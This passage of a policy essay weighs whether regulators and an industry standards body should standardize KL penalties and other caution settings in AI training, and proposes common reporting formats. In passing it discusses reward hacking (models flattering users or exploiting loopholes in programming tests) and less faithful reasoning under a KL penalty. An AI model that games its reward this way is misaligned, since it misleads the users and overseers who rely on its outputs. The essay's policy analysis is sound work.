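| Image recognition | Yes | The program misreads an image, though seldom in a real attack | None |
| Aircraft structures | Yes | The structure breaks | Aviation regulators |
| AI training | No for β, partly for measured KL | Reward hacking, in many forms | The European Commission, with limited reach |

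A shared number always needs a stable unit, but it needs the other two conditions only if people rely on it for safety. Image researchers needed to compare results, so an unenforced convention was enough. The Census Bureau met all three conditions for its own data, but its value didn't bind anyone else.

AI training mostly fails the first condition. Measured KL comes closer to meeting it than β does, and developers could make their KL figures comparable by agreeing on a set of prompts and a maximum answer length.

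Reward hacking is harder to cover with a common standard. Researchers have measured it many times, but it can mean flattery in one model and exploiting a programming test in another. These failures occur at different distances from the reference model and cause different harms.

Authority varies by country. The Commission can demand documents and fine companies, but EU law doesn't clearly cover β, and the "safety margin" in its Code of Practice concerns acceptable risk, not training. Britain has less power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists this lack of legal power among ten gaps in British policy, along with defining which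 risks are acceptable and controls on training. The last two are the most relevant here, because a regulator can't say how cautious training should be until it has decided how much harm is acceptable.

### Current work on standards

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, sets out a plan for developing good technical practice with companies and other governments. It responds to the British prime minister's promise, three weeks earlier, to work toward principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute thinks AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It hopes the work "could later inform formal technical standards", but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

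Because the plan focuses on development, it could cover training. However, its introduction doesn't mention reward penalties or any other setting that controls caution. AISI staff would be well placed to add such a setting to the plan, since three of them ran the experiment in which a KL penalty made a model's reasoning less faithful.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. Rubio-Licht reports that the idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or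 early in 2027.

The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they modeled it on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel firms, but nobody has yet set out what powers the new body would have to enforce its standards. FINRA also answers to a government agency. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

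The Chinese journalist 李佳 (Li Jia), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

None of these covers how cautious training should be. Certification could help indirectly if auditors had to show that they can trace a penalty through the code and measure KL divergence.

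The planners are still debating whether the body should run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models probably won't be in the first round of assessments. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry the body could shut competitors out of writing the standards.

In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. None of the ten headings refers to a caution level. The newest pledge is even more general. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for a human-centered approach to AI.

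### The case for waiting

There are good reasons not to standardize the caution level now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and warns that new safety practices can undermine established ways of managing risk. The same KL penalty (β = 0.001) improved both skills in one Qwen3 model and worsened both in a larger one, so a rule based on either model would have been wrong for the other.

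Standards also go out of date. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and are updated less often than companies' own frameworks. If a committee had required a KL penalty in 2024, developers would have had to keep it for mathematics just as many were finding they didn't need it. The committee would also have had little reason to include newer methods, such as the one that protects a model's old skills without discouraging correct answers.

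A bad standard might do more harm than no standard. A company that met a minimum β could point to its compliance after a failure, even if its engineers knew that the penalty did nothing. People also keep using a number long after others have pointed out its weaknesses, as with the 8/255 limit, because switching to a new one would make it harder to compare their results with earlier work.

### Starting with reporting formats

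But waiting won't produce a consensus if every company keeps its results to itself or measures them differently. If one company published a divergence of 20 nats and another published 27.5, the whole gap could come from their choice of prompts, as it did for the two auditors in the earlier example.

A common reporting format would fix this without anyone having to decide how cautious training should be. Developers would measure KL on the same public prompts, with the policy first in the divergence and the same limit on answer length. They would also report results on the same tests of reward hacking, the values they tried, and why they chose one. After a few dozen such reports, researchers could check whether models with higher KL exploited more loopholes, and on which kinds of task. A shared safety factor would be much more plausible if they found a strong pattern, but a limit on KL would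 be a mistake if they found none.

This resembles the proposed register for ε and would share some of its weaknesses. Companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary register, so the entries would make the industry look more cautious than it is. Companies might also copy a well-known competitor's setting, as they did when they dropped the KL penalty. Requiring companies to report the effects of every value they tried, not only the one they chose, would at least make blind copying harder to justify.

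Without new legal powers, the companies' standards body could adopt such a format when it writes its rules for reporting incidents, and AISI could include one in its work on good practice. A regulator would have to require reports from companies that don't want to publish them, and the Commission is in the best position to do so because developers already have to give it documents about their training. The regulator could then also require the largest developers to follow a procedure for choosing the level of pessimism, which would include trying at least one higher and one lower value. It could later set limits on results for harms that have reliable tests, such as exploiting loopholes in programming tasks, but limits for flattery and bad advice would have to wait for better tests.
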